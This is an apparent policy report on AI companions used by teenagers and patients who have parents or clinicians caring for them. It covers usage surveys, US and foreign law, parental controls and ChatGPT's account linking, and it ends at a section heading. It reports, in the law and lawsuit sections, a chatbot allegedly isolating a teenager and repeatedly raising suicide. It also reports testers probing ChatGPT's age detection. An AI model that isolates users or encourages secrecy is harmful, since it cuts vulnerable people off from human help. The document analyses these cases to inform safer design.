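# Designing AI companions for users who have parents or clinicians caring for them

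## Who is involved and what each person needs

An AI companion is an AI system that a person uses for conversation, emotional support or a continuing relationship. Some are made for this purpose, such as Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters, and Replika, which gives each user an artificial friend. Others are general assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that people have come to confide in.

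Many of these users have someone looking after them, such as a teenager's parents, a patient's therapist or psychiatrist, or a brother or sister who notices when things start to go wrong for an adult with a long illness. These carers can do things a companion cannot, such as change a prescription, lock up the pills or sit with someone through a bad night. A companion that keeps carers out may leave a user alone with a dangerous problem, but the user may lose the one place where they felt able to talk if it reports to those carers. Designers therefore have to work out how parents, clinicians and relatives can take part without putting the user under surveillance.

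### Why general assistants count

Researchers increasingly define companions by how people use them. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, count ChatGPT or Claude as a companion when young people use it to talk about their day, share feelings or role-play social situations, but not when they use it to complete a task. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026), in *What Parents Can See*, made the same distinction in collecting 1,628 posts about young people's companions from parenting and teenager forums on Reddit. They kept a post about ChatGPT if someone was venting to it and dropped it if it was only about homework. Of the teenagers' posts that named a product, 62% mentioned Character.AI and 28% mentioned ChatGPT, while parents named ChatGPT most often.

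The American Psychological Association took a similar view in its health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support*, a response to the advisory from a charity that works to prevent youth suicide, argues that the main risk comes from young people using general chatbots for purposes they weren't designed for. The makers of these chatbots avoid therapeutic claims, so regulators do not treat the products as therapy. The charity wants products to be regulated by what they do, regardless of how they are marketed. Designers therefore can't rely much on a product's label. A young person may use the same account for homework in the afternoon and for companionship at midnight, so the protections have to work when the product is used as a companion.

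### How many people confide in one

RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 from November 2025. In the survey, 19.2% had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counseling from a professional.

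Other surveys give figures from 12% to nearly two-thirds, mostly because their questions and samples differed. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI*, a national survey from autumn 2025, 12% of those aged 13 to 17 said they had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from the children's media advocacy group Common Sense Media, used a looser phrase, "discussing your feelings or personal problems". In March 2026, 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 (a little under a third of all the children in the sample) said they had done that. Among users aged 16 and 17, the share was 48%.

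The highest figures come from The Jed Foundation (2026), which surveyed more than 5,500 students and reported in July that nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. When the full results came out in October, OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that nearly two-thirds used AI for schoolwork and also used it as a companion or when distressed. The students attended schools enrolled in the foundation's own programs, so the sample is not nationally representative, and students who use a chatbot while sad are not always asking about their sadness. There is less evidence from outside the United States. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third of the more than 16,000 young people Gallup surveyed around the world said they had an AI companion.

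In the Common Sense Media survey, 56% of children said they would talk first to a trusted adult about feelings or personal problems, 32% to a friend and 5% to a chatbot. But among children who rated their happiness at six or lower out of ten, 16% chose the chatbot. Heavy reliance seems to be concentrated among the children whom parents and clinicians most need to reach.

Adults confide in these systems too. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for help with their mental health, as have almost half of those in severe distress. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with general assistants. Of the companion users in that survey, 31% had brought family issues to the AI, according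 to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. The relative who might receive a warning about a user is therefore fairly often someone the user has complained about.

People already in care are more likely to use a companion. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the journal article on the RAND survey, found that young people who had spoken with a physician about their mental health in the past six months had 1.89 times the odds of using a chatbot for mental health advice, after adjusting for age, sex and other characteristics. The size of the effect is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). In that group, 28% used a chatbot this way, according to EMARKETER's *1 in 5 youths now use AI for mental health support*. British practitioners have also noticed patients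 using AI for support, with a 49% rise over a year, according to *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026). These figures don't show that chatbots make people ill, since people in distress may look for help wherever they can find it.

In the RAND survey, 63% of young people who took mental health advice from a chatbot had not told anyone about it. A parent, a therapist and an AI companion may therefore all be responding to a teenager's depression when only the teenager knows about all three.

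### What each person knows, wants and answers for

Users know the most about their own situation, including things that others will learn only if the user tells them. They want a companion partly for practical reasons, because therapists are scarce and expensive and a chatbot answers at once. They also want privacy and a listener who will not judge them. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbot safety for adolescents, cites earlier research in which teenagers often feared that telling a health provider something would bring their parents into it. Users know much less about how chatbots work. In the Common Sense Media survey, 71% of children understood that a chatbot might train on what they typed, but only 35% knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. A young user in danger should not have to manage it alone, even with good advice from a companion.

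Parents know the child's history, how the child sleeps, and what is in the medicine cabinet. They are legally responsible for a minor and want to hear about danger early. Yet in Pew Research Center's *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, only 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. Only 18% of parents would accept a chatbot as a source of emotional support for their child, and about four in ten had never discussed chatbots with their teenager.

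Researchers call what parents do about a child's technology use parental mediation, and they distinguish four kinds. Berkane and colleagues looked for each of them in 139 posts from parenting forums:

| Kind of mediation | What the parent does | Share of parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | Limits or blocks access | 39% |
| Supervision | Monitors without taking part | 37% |
| Instructive | Discusses rules or risks | 32% |
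| Co-use | Takes part in the interaction | 3% |

A post could describe more than one kind. The sample is small, and parents who have just found something alarming are probably more likely to post, so the shares describe worried parents on Reddit better than parents in general. The pattern still fits what parents can observe. Hours of late-night use leave traces outside the chat, and sexual messages stand out in the log, but a teenager venting about a fight with a friend is harder to notice. Sexual or age-inappropriate content came up as a risk in 47% of parents' posts and 6% of teenagers' posts, while emotional support came up as a benefit in 5% of parents' posts and 27% of teenagers'. Because restriction and supervision act on what parents can already see, parents are most likely to hear about the rest through discussion.

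Clinicians know the diagnosis, medication and treatment plan, but may see the patient for only an hour a week. A therapist would want to know if a patient has started asking an AI companion whether the pills are worth taking, but may not want two hundred pages of transcript, because people could then expect someone to read them and act. Clinicians are responsible for the treatment and must protect the patient's confidentiality, with exceptions for serious danger.

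The company stores the conversations and can examine them at any time, but it knows almost nothing about the user's home. It cannot easily tell whether a child is frightened or playing a part, or whether a father is kind or violent. It is responsible for how the companion behaves, what it stores and whom it contacts. The Jed Foundation argues that companies should not use mental health disclosures for advertising, personalization or model training unless the user explicitly opts in. A company may also earn more when people keep talking, which gives it a reason not to refer them to someone else. This conflict of interest is the background to lawsuits in which families allege that a chatbot drew a teenager away from them.

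Parents and adolescents can also disagree about how a companion should talk. Kim and colleagues showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two short conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored the student's ideas. In one, the chatbot spoke warmly and promised always to be there. In the other, it gave similar guidance but pointed out that AI has no feelings. The adolescents more often preferred the warm version, and parents preferred the plainer one more often than their children did. Adolescents who preferred the warm version had poorer relationships with family and friends and reported more stress and anxiety. Participants only read transcripts and didn't use a companion for months, so the experiment can't establish which style does more good. But it suggests that a companion designed only to suit parents might lose the adolescents who have the fewest other people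 to talk to.

### A teenager's growing say, and an adult's

Capacity means the ability to understand a decision, weigh it and express a choice. It grows gradually and depends on the decision. A 15-year-old may judge well whether to tell her mother about a quarrel at school but judge badly, at two in the morning, whether to stop taking an antidepressant. Berkane and colleagues note that teenagers are more sensitive than adults to what others think of them and that their control over emotions is still maturing. But the teenagers in their study did recognize risks. They raised attachment and dependence most often, in 19% of their posts, compared with 16% of parents' posts. English law has recognized that capacity grows gradually since the Gillick case of 1985, in which the House of Lords held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if they understand well enough what it involves.

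A fixed rule for everyone under 18 fits badly. It is reasonable for a parent to know more about a 13-year-old's use than a 17-year-old's, and for the older teenager to have more say over what the parent learns. Both teenagers should get an explanation they can follow.

An adult patient decides by default who knows what, and a mother or husband gains no right to information simply by caring for them. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person is presumed to have the capacity to make a decision unless someone establishes otherwise, and an unwise decision alone does not prove that they lack it. Illness can still remove capacity for a time, as severe mania sometimes does. An adult who expects this can plan for it while well, for instance by naming a trusted contact, who will receive a message called a safety alert if a conversation suggests serious danger.

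### Handoff, disclosure and transparency

A handoff transfers a user to a person who can help. Disclosure means telling someone else what the user said. Transparency means telling people how the system behaves, including what it stores, what triggers an alert, and who receives it.

Confusing handoff, disclosure and transparency makes the choice between privacy and safety look harder than it is. A companion can connect a user to a crisis counselor and let the user decide what to say, which is a handoff without disclosure. A company can also be transparent with a mother about exactly how its alerts work without showing her any of her son's messages. Kim and colleagues use "transparency" more narrowly, to mean a chatbot's reminders that it is not human and has no feelings.

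Some evidence suggests that handoffs matter. In The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, young people more often described neutral or negative experiences when AI replaced care than when it was part of wider support. People with no access to care may have been worse off to begin with, so the comparison does not prove that a handoff would have helped them.

### When oversight becomes surveillance

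Four questions give a working test for any arrangement that passes information about a user to someone else:

1. Does the user know about it, including who receives what?
2. Did the user agree to it?
3. Does the information serve a stated purpose and go no further?
4. Can the user end it?

When a father secretly reads his daughter's chat history, the answer to all four questions is no. The answers are all yes when an adult names a friend to receive safety alerts, knows what an alert will contain and can remove the friend at any time. Most arrangements for teenagers fall in between, because a parent may insist on some oversight of a 13-year-old who would refuse it, and the child cannot always switch it off. When the child hasn't agreed, knowledge and purpose matter more. The child should at least be told what the parent will see and why, and a parent who receives information to prevent self-harm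 should not use it in an argument about a boyfriend. Agreement given under threat of losing the phone counts for little, and a child who agrees at 13 may no longer agree at 17.

An arrangement can be acceptable even when the answer to the test is no. Parents whose child attempted suicide last month, for example, may have good reason to watch closely. But the test requires both the parents and the company whose product they use to admit that this is surveillance and decide when it will stop.

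### Three invented cases

Hannah is 15 and sees a therapist every week for depression. Her mother drives her there, gets on well with her and worries about her. Most nights Hannah talks to a general-purpose AI assistant, often about what came up in therapy, and she hasn't told either of them. Her mother and therapist are well placed to help, but clumsy monitoring could make Hannah stop confiding in anyone.

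Joel is 17 and afraid of his father, who pays for the phone and has the password to most things in the house. Joel has told a companion what happens when his father drinks. Messaging "a parent" could put him in danger, and so could suggesting that he talk things over at home. Mock and colleagues account for this in their test by treating some adults as unsafe or unavailable. Joel needs another adult, perhaps a school counselor, and he needs the companion to ask which adults are safe instead of assuming.

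Renata is 34 and has bipolar disorder. She sees a psychiatrist every two months and trusts her sister Paula, who has twice spotted an episode before Renata did. When Renata is becoming manic, she sleeps three hours a night and writes to her companion until dawn. She wants Paula to hear about it when she is well, but once manic she may feel better than she has in years and want Paula removed at once. The fourth question then has no comfortable answer, because Renata has the right to end the arrangement but set it up for the very week when she would try to end it.

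## What the law requires

Laws specific to AI companions are new, and in the United States they come from the states rather than Congress. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, 2026). Twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

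California and New York have gone furthest in regulating AI companions. California's first law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not bots used only for tasks such as customer service or technical help. A general assistant that a teenager confides in therefore seems to fall under the law, whatever its maker calls it. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, for users under 18, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). It is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. New York's law of October 2026, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), adds to a state law on AI companions that took effect in 2025.

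Senator Ted Cruz and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *Children’s Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026), or CHATBOT Act, in the U.S. Senate in April 2026. It has not become law. In August, a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals, some of them about chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House had already passed a package that several senators called "toothless", and the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

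| Law | Who must comply | In force | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Companies offering AI companions | November 2025 | State attorney general |
| California SB 243 | Companies offering companion platforms | January 2026 | Anyone injured by a violation |
| New York, 2026 | Companies offering most conversational AI | January 2027 | State attorney general |
| California Adam's Law | Companies offering companions to under-18s | July 2027 for most duties | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents for some violations |
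| Federal CHATBOT Act | Services that mainly provide a chatbot | Not law | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |

California's switch from SB 243 to Adam's Law appears to leave a gap in protections for minors. SB 243 requires companies to tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexual content. Adam's Law repeals these duties and sets no later date for the repeal, so under the state's usual rule they end in January 2027, six months before their replacements begin.

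### Crisis referral

California's SB 243 prohibits a company from letting its AI companion talk with users in the state unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing the companion from producing content about suicide and self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must refer them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. New York's 2025 law imposes a similar duty. Both laws cover adults as well as minors.

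From July 2027, companies must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the past year. The figure will measure how often a notice appeared on a screen, but not whether anyone called or got through. Even if a company has a protocol, only testing can establish whether its chatbot follows it late in a long conversation.

Adam's Law adds a stronger duty toward minors. If the company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent through a linked account, connect the child directly to 988 (the national crisis line) or a similar service, or do both. The direct connection resembles a warm handoff, because the child doesn't have to find and dial a number. A company can meet the duty through this connection alone, without notifying a parent.

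### Parental consent

The main age threshold in American law is 13. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA), a service that is aimed at children under 13, or knows that it has them as users, must get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting their personal information. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) points out that many companies avoid this requirement by barring under-13s. Neither California nor New York requires a parent's consent before a teenager can use an AI companion.

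Under the CHATBOT Act, a child under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account, which gives a parent control of the settings. For users aged 13 to 17, the company would have to notify a parent and get consent before the teenager could open an account. It would also have to close existing teenage accounts that lacked consent. If a parent later withdrew consent, the company would have to disable the account. Joel's father could refuse consent or withdraw it later, and either way he would learn that Joel had wanted an account.

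In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets 16 as the age at which children can consent to online services using their data, and lets member states lower it to 13. Britain chose 13 in its version. The age matters only when a company relies on consent as its legal ground for using data. Under an explanatory recital in the GDPR, parental consent should not be necessary for preventive or counseling services offered directly to a child. British law has a similar exemption. A companion sold as entertainment would struggle to claim it. In Canada, Quebec requires parental consent for collecting personal information from children under 14.

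### Parental controls

From July 2027, Adam's Law will require companies to set four defaults for minors that only a parent can change. By default, the companion keeps no memories between conversations and sends no push notifications, and the child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Users aged 16 and 17 may still reopen stored conversations, as long as the company does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile. Parents of children under 16 must also be able to switch off access. Companies must promote these controls to parents and, by 2028, test whether parents and children can find and use them.

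If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay fixed. Joel could use a companion without his father's involvement, but only for two hours a day and without lasting memory. The required controls do not include parental access to the child's messages. Parents can still use California's general privacy law to request a child's personal information, where that law allows it.

The CHATBOT Act would give parents far more control through a family account, with time limits and switches for rewards, notifications, purchases and unprompted messages. The account would also give them a full record of the child's conversations and tools to "monitor, analyze, and understand" them "at scale". Parents of teenagers could consent and still decline the family account, but the company would then have to lock many settings at their most protective level. A mother who trusted her 17-year-old and wanted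 to loosen those settings would have to open a family account, which would also let her read all the teenager's conversations.

Neither New York's law nor Britain's Children's Code, a set of data protection standards in full effect since 2021, requires parental controls. But under the code, a service that lets parents monitor a child must show the child an obvious sign when monitoring is happening. This makes the first question in the test for surveillance, whether the user knows about the monitoring, a regulatory standard.

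### Notice to parents

Adam's Law bars a company from sending a parent a safety alert if doing so risks serious harm to the child. When the company does alert a parent, it must tell the child that it is doing so. It must also explain in advance, to any child with a linked account, that such alerts are possible. The first rule protects Joel only if the company has some way of finding out that his father is violent.

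A separate duty applies if a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its companion. The company must notify a parent where practicable, if it has not already done so, and keep the relevant records for at least three years. This provision has no exception for a dangerous parent. To avoid telling Joel's father, a company would have to argue that doing so was not "practicable", and a court may not read the word that way.

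The CHATBOT Act would alert parents when a child tried to bypass the controls, but the bill's list of family-account features contains no alert for suicidal messages. A father could learn within minutes that his daughter had tried to extend her time limit, but he would have to read the transcript to learn that she had written about suicide. New York's law requires no notice to parents. None of these laws requires a company to contact an adult user's relatives, so Renata's sister will be told only if Renata and the company have arranged it.

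### Limits on companion behavior

California and New York both prohibit companions from drawing a young user away from human help. Under California's Adam's Law, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging a child from sharing health or safety concerns with a professional or an "appropriate adult", or from encouraging the child to hide their use of it or get around parental controls. New York's law bans messages that encourage secrecy, isolation or not seeking help. The term "appropriate adult" lets a companion suggest that Joel talk to a school counselor instead of his father. California also expressly permits companions to give information about abuse, neglect and other unsafe circumstances.

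Both states forbid companions from claiming to have human feelings and restrict flattery. California also bans simulated romance and encouraging a child to rely on the companion for emotional support. A companion there may not try to diagnose or treat a minor unless it is designed to do so and is subject to federal rules on both medical devices and health privacy. Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a companion and, from 2029, submit to independent audits. Smaller companies are exempt from the audits until 2032.

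New York's list of twelve banned features makes things more difficult for a designer who wants to involve carers. It bans unprompted questions about a user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If Joel writes only that he doesn't want to go home tonight, a good listener would ask whether he is frightened, but it is unclear whether a companion may. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press more generally that the law doesn't settle "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, ABC News, 2026). The state attorney general can clarify this through regulations, but companies face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation from January.

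The New York law also affects adults, because a company may offer the banned features only to users it has determined, by an approved method, not to be minors. Anyone who has not passed an age check must get the restricted version. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft would effectively ban minors from useful tools. The final text bans features instead of access, so the effect on minors depends on whether companies can build a useful assistant without those features.

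Other countries rely more on broad rules:

- The EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm since February 2025. Since August 2026 companies must also make sure people know when they are talking to AI.
- Britain's Online Safety Act requires services that host users' content, including chatbots that users create and share, to protect children from material promoting suicide or self-harm. Some one-to-one chatbots fell outside it, and in February 2026 the government announced that it would bring all chatbots under the act's rules on illegal content.
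- Australia has had industry codes since March 2026 that require companion providers to keep sexual, self-harm and suicide material from children, with age checks where the risk calls for them.
- Canada's established duties come mainly from privacy law. Its federal online harms bill lapsed in January 2025.

### Data protection

Adam's Law prohibits companies from selling what they learn from a child's conversations or using it to target advertising. They may use or share the information only when necessary to provide the service the child asked for, protect safety or security, or meet legal obligations. California's rule is close to The Jed Foundation's position on mental health disclosures, but it applies only to minors.

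New York's law instead bars a companion from using anything a minor said about health, well-being or personal matters more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session. The ban covers using this information but not storing it, although Governor Kathy Hochul said when announcing the law that chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" it, according to LaCasse.

This rule protects teenagers from companies that exploit what they confided in past conversations, but it also stops a companion from helping with treatment over time. If Hannah lived in New York and told her assistant on Monday that she and her therapist had agreed on a plan for bad nights, the assistant could not use the plan on Tuesday unless she explained it again. It might also be unable to connect hopeless remarks from several evenings. New York's ban has no exception for information necessary to keep the child safe,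 as California's default against memory does.

The GDPR gives health information special protection for adults as well as children, and a company that offers AI companions will usually need explicit consent to use it. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because the company had no effective age checks. Canada's federal privacy law requires meaningful consent, and Australia's parliament gave its privacy regulator until December 10, 2026, to produce a children's online privacy code.

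### Where medical confidentiality stops

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers particular organizations: health insurers, data clearinghouses, most health care providers, and the contractors that handle patient information for them. Whether it covers a chatbot therefore depends on who provides the chatbot and for whom, though many Americans assume that federal law protects anything they say about their health.

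If Hannah's clinic gave her a companion as part of her care, the company running it would normally be the clinic's contractor, and HIPAA's medical privacy rules would apply. Those rules don't apply when she uses a general assistant on her own phone, even if she types in her diagnosis, uploads a letter from her therapist, or writes about self-harm.

Other laws protect some health data that HIPAA does not. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, and its breach rule covers some health apps outside HIPAA. Washington State has protected consumer health data more broadly since 2024, and California treats some mental health apps as health care providers. A general assistant may fall outside the California rule because it does not present itself as a mental health service.

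Privilege is a separate protection that lets a person keep certain communications out of court. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognized a privilege for confidential communications between patients and licensed psychotherapists in federal cases, and every state has some version of it. A companion has no license, so a user who confides in one on their own initiative should assume that the privilege doesn't apply. In a custody dispute, for example, a husband's lawyer could seek his wife's chat records, even though her therapist could often refuse to testify. If a clinic provides the companion as part of therapy, the argument for privilege is stronger but largely untested.

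Some states let minors consent to mental health treatment without a parent. In California, a child of 12 or older who is mature enough can consent to outpatient counseling. The counselor must involve a parent unless, after talking with the child, the counselor decides that involving one would be inappropriate. Washington State lets minors aged 13 and over consent to outpatient mental health treatment. When minors lawfully consent on their own, HIPAA generally gives them control over the records of that treatment, subject to state law. A provider who reasonably believes that a parent is abusive can also refuse to recognize that parent as the child's representative.

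These laws apply to care from professionals, not from AI companions. A 15-year-old in California could see a counselor without her mother's consent, but under the CHATBOT Act she would need that consent to open an account with an AI assistant. If she wrote about the counseling in a family account, her mother could read it. The bill's family-account provisions have no counterpart to the counselor's judgment or to HIPAA's exception for abusive parents. The bill would override only conflicting state laws, so the consent laws would remain in force, but a parent could still learn through the chatbot what the counselor had lawfully withheld.

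### The dispute over mandatory parental controls

Sponsors of the CHATBOT Act believe parents have too little power over their children's use of chatbots. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) argues that parents should be able to limit harmful features, protect privacy and guide how chatbots interact with their children. Parents can't do this if they don't know their child has an account. The Pew survey suggests that many parents don't know their teenager uses chatbots, and a required notice at sign-up would reach some of them. It would not reach parents whose teenagers give a false age, because the bill doesn't require companies to check users' ages.

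Bereaved parents make a more specific argument. Maria Raine, Adam's mother, testified for California's bill. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's lead author, says the chatbot presented itself as the only one who could understand her son's pain and mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times more than Adam did. Hochul read out a letter from a California mother whose son had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he intended to kill himself. Such cases give good reason to stop a companion from isolating a child and to involve a human when the danger is serious. They are weaker support for giving every parent every transcript, which the law named after Adam does not do.

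The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that Congress would force one model of parenting on every family. Mullin, writing for the EFF, argues that parents want different things for an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old, but every company would have to build the same monitoring system. The objection is partly overstated because, as Mullin acknowledges, a teenager's parents could decline the family account. But they could not decline the consent process, and the locked defaults would push parents who wanted any flexibility toward full access.

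Mullin also warns that the transcripts would become a "vault" attractive to hackers, litigants and relatives in family disputes. Companies already store many of these conversations, so some of this danger already exists, but the bill would add access through the parent's login, the kind Joel has most reason to fear. The bill says it does not require age checks, but a company could be liable if the circumstances implied that a user was a minor. Mullin therefore plausibly predicts that cautious companies would start asking for identification or face scans.

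The EFF's comparison with library books is less persuasive. A 17-year-old can borrow a book without a parent's permission, but a book cannot reply to a confession or urge the reader to keep it secret. Mullin would prefer regulators to use existing law against deceptive and unsafe products. Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in October 2026, so existing law has some force, but a lawsuit usually comes after a child has been hurt.

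The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, wants parental tools without bans or universal age checks. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, calls the CHATBOT Act flawed but credits it with recognizing parents' role. Ambrose proposes letting parents mark a device once as a child's, which would signal to apps that the user is a child without requiring them to collect identity documents. This would intrude less on privacy than checking everyone's age. But marking a device is optional, so it would do least for children with inattentive parents, and parental settings cannot make a badly designed companion safe.

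Advocates of a ban doubt that parents can manage the task. EPPC's *Model Legislation*, from the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center, calls it "near impossible" for a parent to find and close every route to a companion, and would require companies to keep children out. A ban would relieve parents of that work and prevent some harmful attachments. But Joel would lose a place where he can describe what happens at home, and the ban would not give him the adult he needs. Parental tools are better than a ban for Hannah, whose mother is likely to use them well, but in Joel's house they could give more power to the person he fears. Neither side's legal argument can settle whether monitoring makes teenagers safer in ordinary families, which is a question for research.

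## Linking accounts and agreeing what stays private

A linked account is a teenager's account joined to a parent's, which lets the parent control some settings or see some information. Before a family exchanges invitations, the company has decided who counts as a teenager, who can act as the parent and how either of them can end the link. ChatGPT is a good example because OpenAI publishes its linking rules in detail.

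### Establishing age

A company can ask users for their date of birth, estimate their age from how they use the product, or check a face or an identity document. Asking for a date of birth collects little information, but a 13-year-old can type any year. Document checks are harder to fool, but they force adults to identify themselves to a service they may be using for its privacy, and some teenagers have no ID. Most users don't have to do anything for the company to estimate their age, but the company has to study what they talk about and when.

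ChatGPT combines self-reported age, age prediction and selfie or ID checks. It automatically puts users who say they are 13 to 17 into a teen mode, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It also estimates which other users are minors from signals such as general topics, time of day and account age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that adults mistaken for minors can correct the error by sending a selfie or an ID to an outside company, Persona. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

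If the system mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager gets none of the teen protections and has little reason to complain. An adult mistaken for a teenager loses some features but can get them back. It therefore makes sense to assume a user is under 18 when the system is unsure, which is the policy in OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction*. Adults lose some privacy under this policy, and some of those in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* objected more to handing over additional personal details than to the extra step.

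The policy doesn't help when the system is confidently wrong. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote in March 2026 that the system had misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that would be about 12 million minors.

*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes how testers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which gets some of its funding from AI companies, tried to get the system to recognize them as minors. Using accounts registered to adults, they sent about 1,000 messages over a week, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Eventually they wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but the accounts stayed in adult mode. The system might have caught them later, but a child in trouble may need protection sooner.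 A user's statement that they are 13 should be enough to switch on the protections while the company checks.

### Inviting and accepting

In ChatGPT, a parent or a teenager can invite the other by phone or email to link accounts, and the link begins only if the other accepts, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Hannah could therefore choose when to invite her mother, perhaps after talking it over with her therapist.

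A parent can link with several teenagers, but each teenager can link with only one parent. This stops separated parents from undoing each other's settings, but it also means nobody sees an alert while the linked parent is asleep or on a plane. A company could let one adult manage the settings and let the teenager choose a second adult who receives only alerts.

Making sure that the "parent" is someone who should have this role is harder. OpenAI runs several identity checks before it links two accounts, which can take hours. A representative defended the delay by asking what would happen if the company linked a teenager to the wrong parent or "a bad actor", according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). Identity checks may catch a stranger posing as a father, but they would not catch Joel's father because he is who he claims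 to be.

Although Joel can decline an invitation to link accounts, his father can stand beside him until he accepts. A company can't prevent this, but it can make refusing less dangerous. It could ask Joel privately whether his father is safe to involve before showing the accept button. It could also show his father the same "Invitation sent" label whether Joel has refused or hasn't answered.

Some youth mental health services already work directly with young people whose parents are absent. In *A qualitative study exploring youth’s experiences*, young people said that after they told a service that a caregiver was not involved in their lives, staff contacted them directly about appointments, passed their confidentiality instructions on to other services and made sure they could get medication on their own.

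Two state attorneys general object to how much control ChatGPT gives teenagers. *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman, claims ChatGPT put children at risk* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, complained in June 2026 that the child, not the parent, controls whether any protections are in place. Oregon argues in a lawsuit filed in November that alerts may never reach anyone because linking is optional. It also alleges that OpenAI did not verify the parental consent its own policies require until August 2026, according to Nair (2026) in *Oregon is suing OpenAI over teen safety*. No court has ruled on these claims.

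Uthmeier overstates the child's control, since teenagers who give their true age get teen protections without a link. But teenagers can also lie about their age, refuse a link or end one. Compulsory linking would involve more parents, but Joel would have to choose between losing his companion and giving his father the controls. Crisis referral and limits on how the companion behaves should therefore apply to every minor, whether or not a parent is linked.

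### What the link changes

Once the accounts are linked, ChatGPT divides control as follows:

| Matter | Parent | Teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and chat history | Cannot read them | Can read them |
| Memory, voice, images, content filter, use of chats for training | Can change the settings | Can see the settings but not change them |
| Quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable | Sets them | Cannot change them |
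| Connected health data | Can switch the feature off but not see the data | Chooses what to connect |
| Ending the link | Can do so at any time | Can do so at any time, but the parent finds out |

Parents also receive safety alerts in limited situations. The alerts include the type of concern but not a transcript, and OpenAI's support staff cannot give parents a transcript on request.

This arrangement protects what the teenager says well, but it gives the parent decisions that a 15-year-old might reasonably want to make. If Hannah's mother switches off the health feature, ChatGPT deletes the health data Hannah had synced, and switching the feature back on does not restore it. Her mother also decides whether OpenAI can train its models on Hannah's conversations. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed this setting as off by default, but by late November OpenAI listed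 it as on. A parent who linked accounts to protect a child could easily miss it. Training should stay off unless both the parent and the teenager agree.

Memory is also on by default where it is available. California will require the opposite default for minors from July 2027.

### Promising privacy with exceptions

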